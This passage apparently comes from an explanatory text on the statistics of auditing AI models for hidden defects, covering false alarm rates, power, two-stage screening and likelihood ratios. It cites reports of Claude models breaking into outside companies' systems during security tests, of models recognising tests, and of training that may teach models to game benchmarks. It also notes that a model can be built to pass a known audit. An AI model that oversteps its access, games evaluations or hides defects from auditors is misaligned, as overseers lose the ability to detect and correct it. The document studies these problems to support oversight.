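The next table uses the same normal distributions as before, with 10 defective models among 1,000. It assigns a loss of 1 unit to a false alarm and a loss of either 10 or 100 units to a miss.

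| False alarm rate | Power | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 203 | 248 |
| 5% | 80% | 70 | 250 |
| 1% | 56% | 54 | 446 |
| 0.1% | 27% | 74 | 728 |

If a miss carries a loss of 100, the expected loss at the 0.1% threshold is almost three times that at the 5% threshold. But the auditor cannot work this out without knowing the false alarm rates, so the objection supports choosing a lenient threshold but not leaving its false alarm rate unmeasured.

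The consequences of an error also depend on what she does after an alarm. Delaying deployment prevents most of the harm to the company. Accusing the supplier as well may protect other customers, but a false accusation could do serious damage. An accusation therefore needs stronger evidence than a delay.

This suggests an audit in two stages. The company first screens all 1,000 models at a false alarm rate of 20%, which is possible with as few as four references, although power would then be somewhat lower than in the table. On average, the screen flags 198 clean models and 9.5 defective ones. The auditor then tries to reproduce a harmful behaviour in each flagged model. If this second test confirms 80% of the defective models and 0.5% of the clean ones, the company makes about eight true accusations and one false one. The overall false alarm rate is 0.1%, the same as with the strictest single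 test, but power is 76% instead of 27%.

The second test's 0.5% false alarm rate has to hold for clean models that the screen has already flagged, and these are likely to be odd. If the second test only measured the same feature on new prompts, it would often react to the same oddity. If it wrongly confirmed 30% of the flagged clean models, there would be 59 false accusations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search of transcripts, carried out after Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but no others as severe. The known incidents are a useful positive control,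 though four is a small number. A narrower search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of them because it left out some transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and even a careful second stage cannot recover what was left out earlier.

An auditor can also report a likelihood ratio instead of comparing the score with a threshold. With the same two curves, an alarm at the 5% threshold has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16, but this is an average over all the scores that raise an alarm. A score exactly at the threshold has a ratio of only 2.7, which would raise a 1% prior to 2.7%. A score at the 0.1% threshold has a ratio of 99, which would raise the same prior to 50%. Someone deciding whether to delay a release and someone deciding whether to sue can both use the likelihood ratio, each weighing the consequences of a mistake for their own decision.

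To calculate the likelihood ratio, an auditor needs to know how both defective and clean models score, and 19 reference models are too few to show much about the tail of either distribution. She can multiply the ratios from several tests only if the tests' errors are independent among clean models and also among defective ones. Two tools that use the same activations will rarely meet that condition, which is another reason to look for evidence in the model's behaviour.

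### What a quiet audit shows

If an audit with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate raises no alarm, the likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.95, or 0.21. A 1% probability of a defect falls to about 0.2%. This is reassuring if the 80% power applies to the kind of defect the model might have. But an audit that raises no alarm is weak evidence of safety, because auditors usually measure power on defects that they or their colleagues planted, and a builder who knows the test can design a model to pass it.

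Training can also undermine a test without anyone intending it. Companies report how their models do on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026) notes that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models it covers are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that the company does not yet know about. One of its four arguments for this is the alignment assessment of those models, and the others concern earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, and the particular training that these models received. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often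 than Anthropic believes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were convincing. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

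A reader who has only the written report can check its argument but cannot measure the power of the audits behind it, and how reassuring it is that an audit found nothing depends heavily on that power. If an audit had 20% power instead of 80%, with the same 5% false alarm rate, finding nothing would lower a 1% probability of a defect only to 0.84%.
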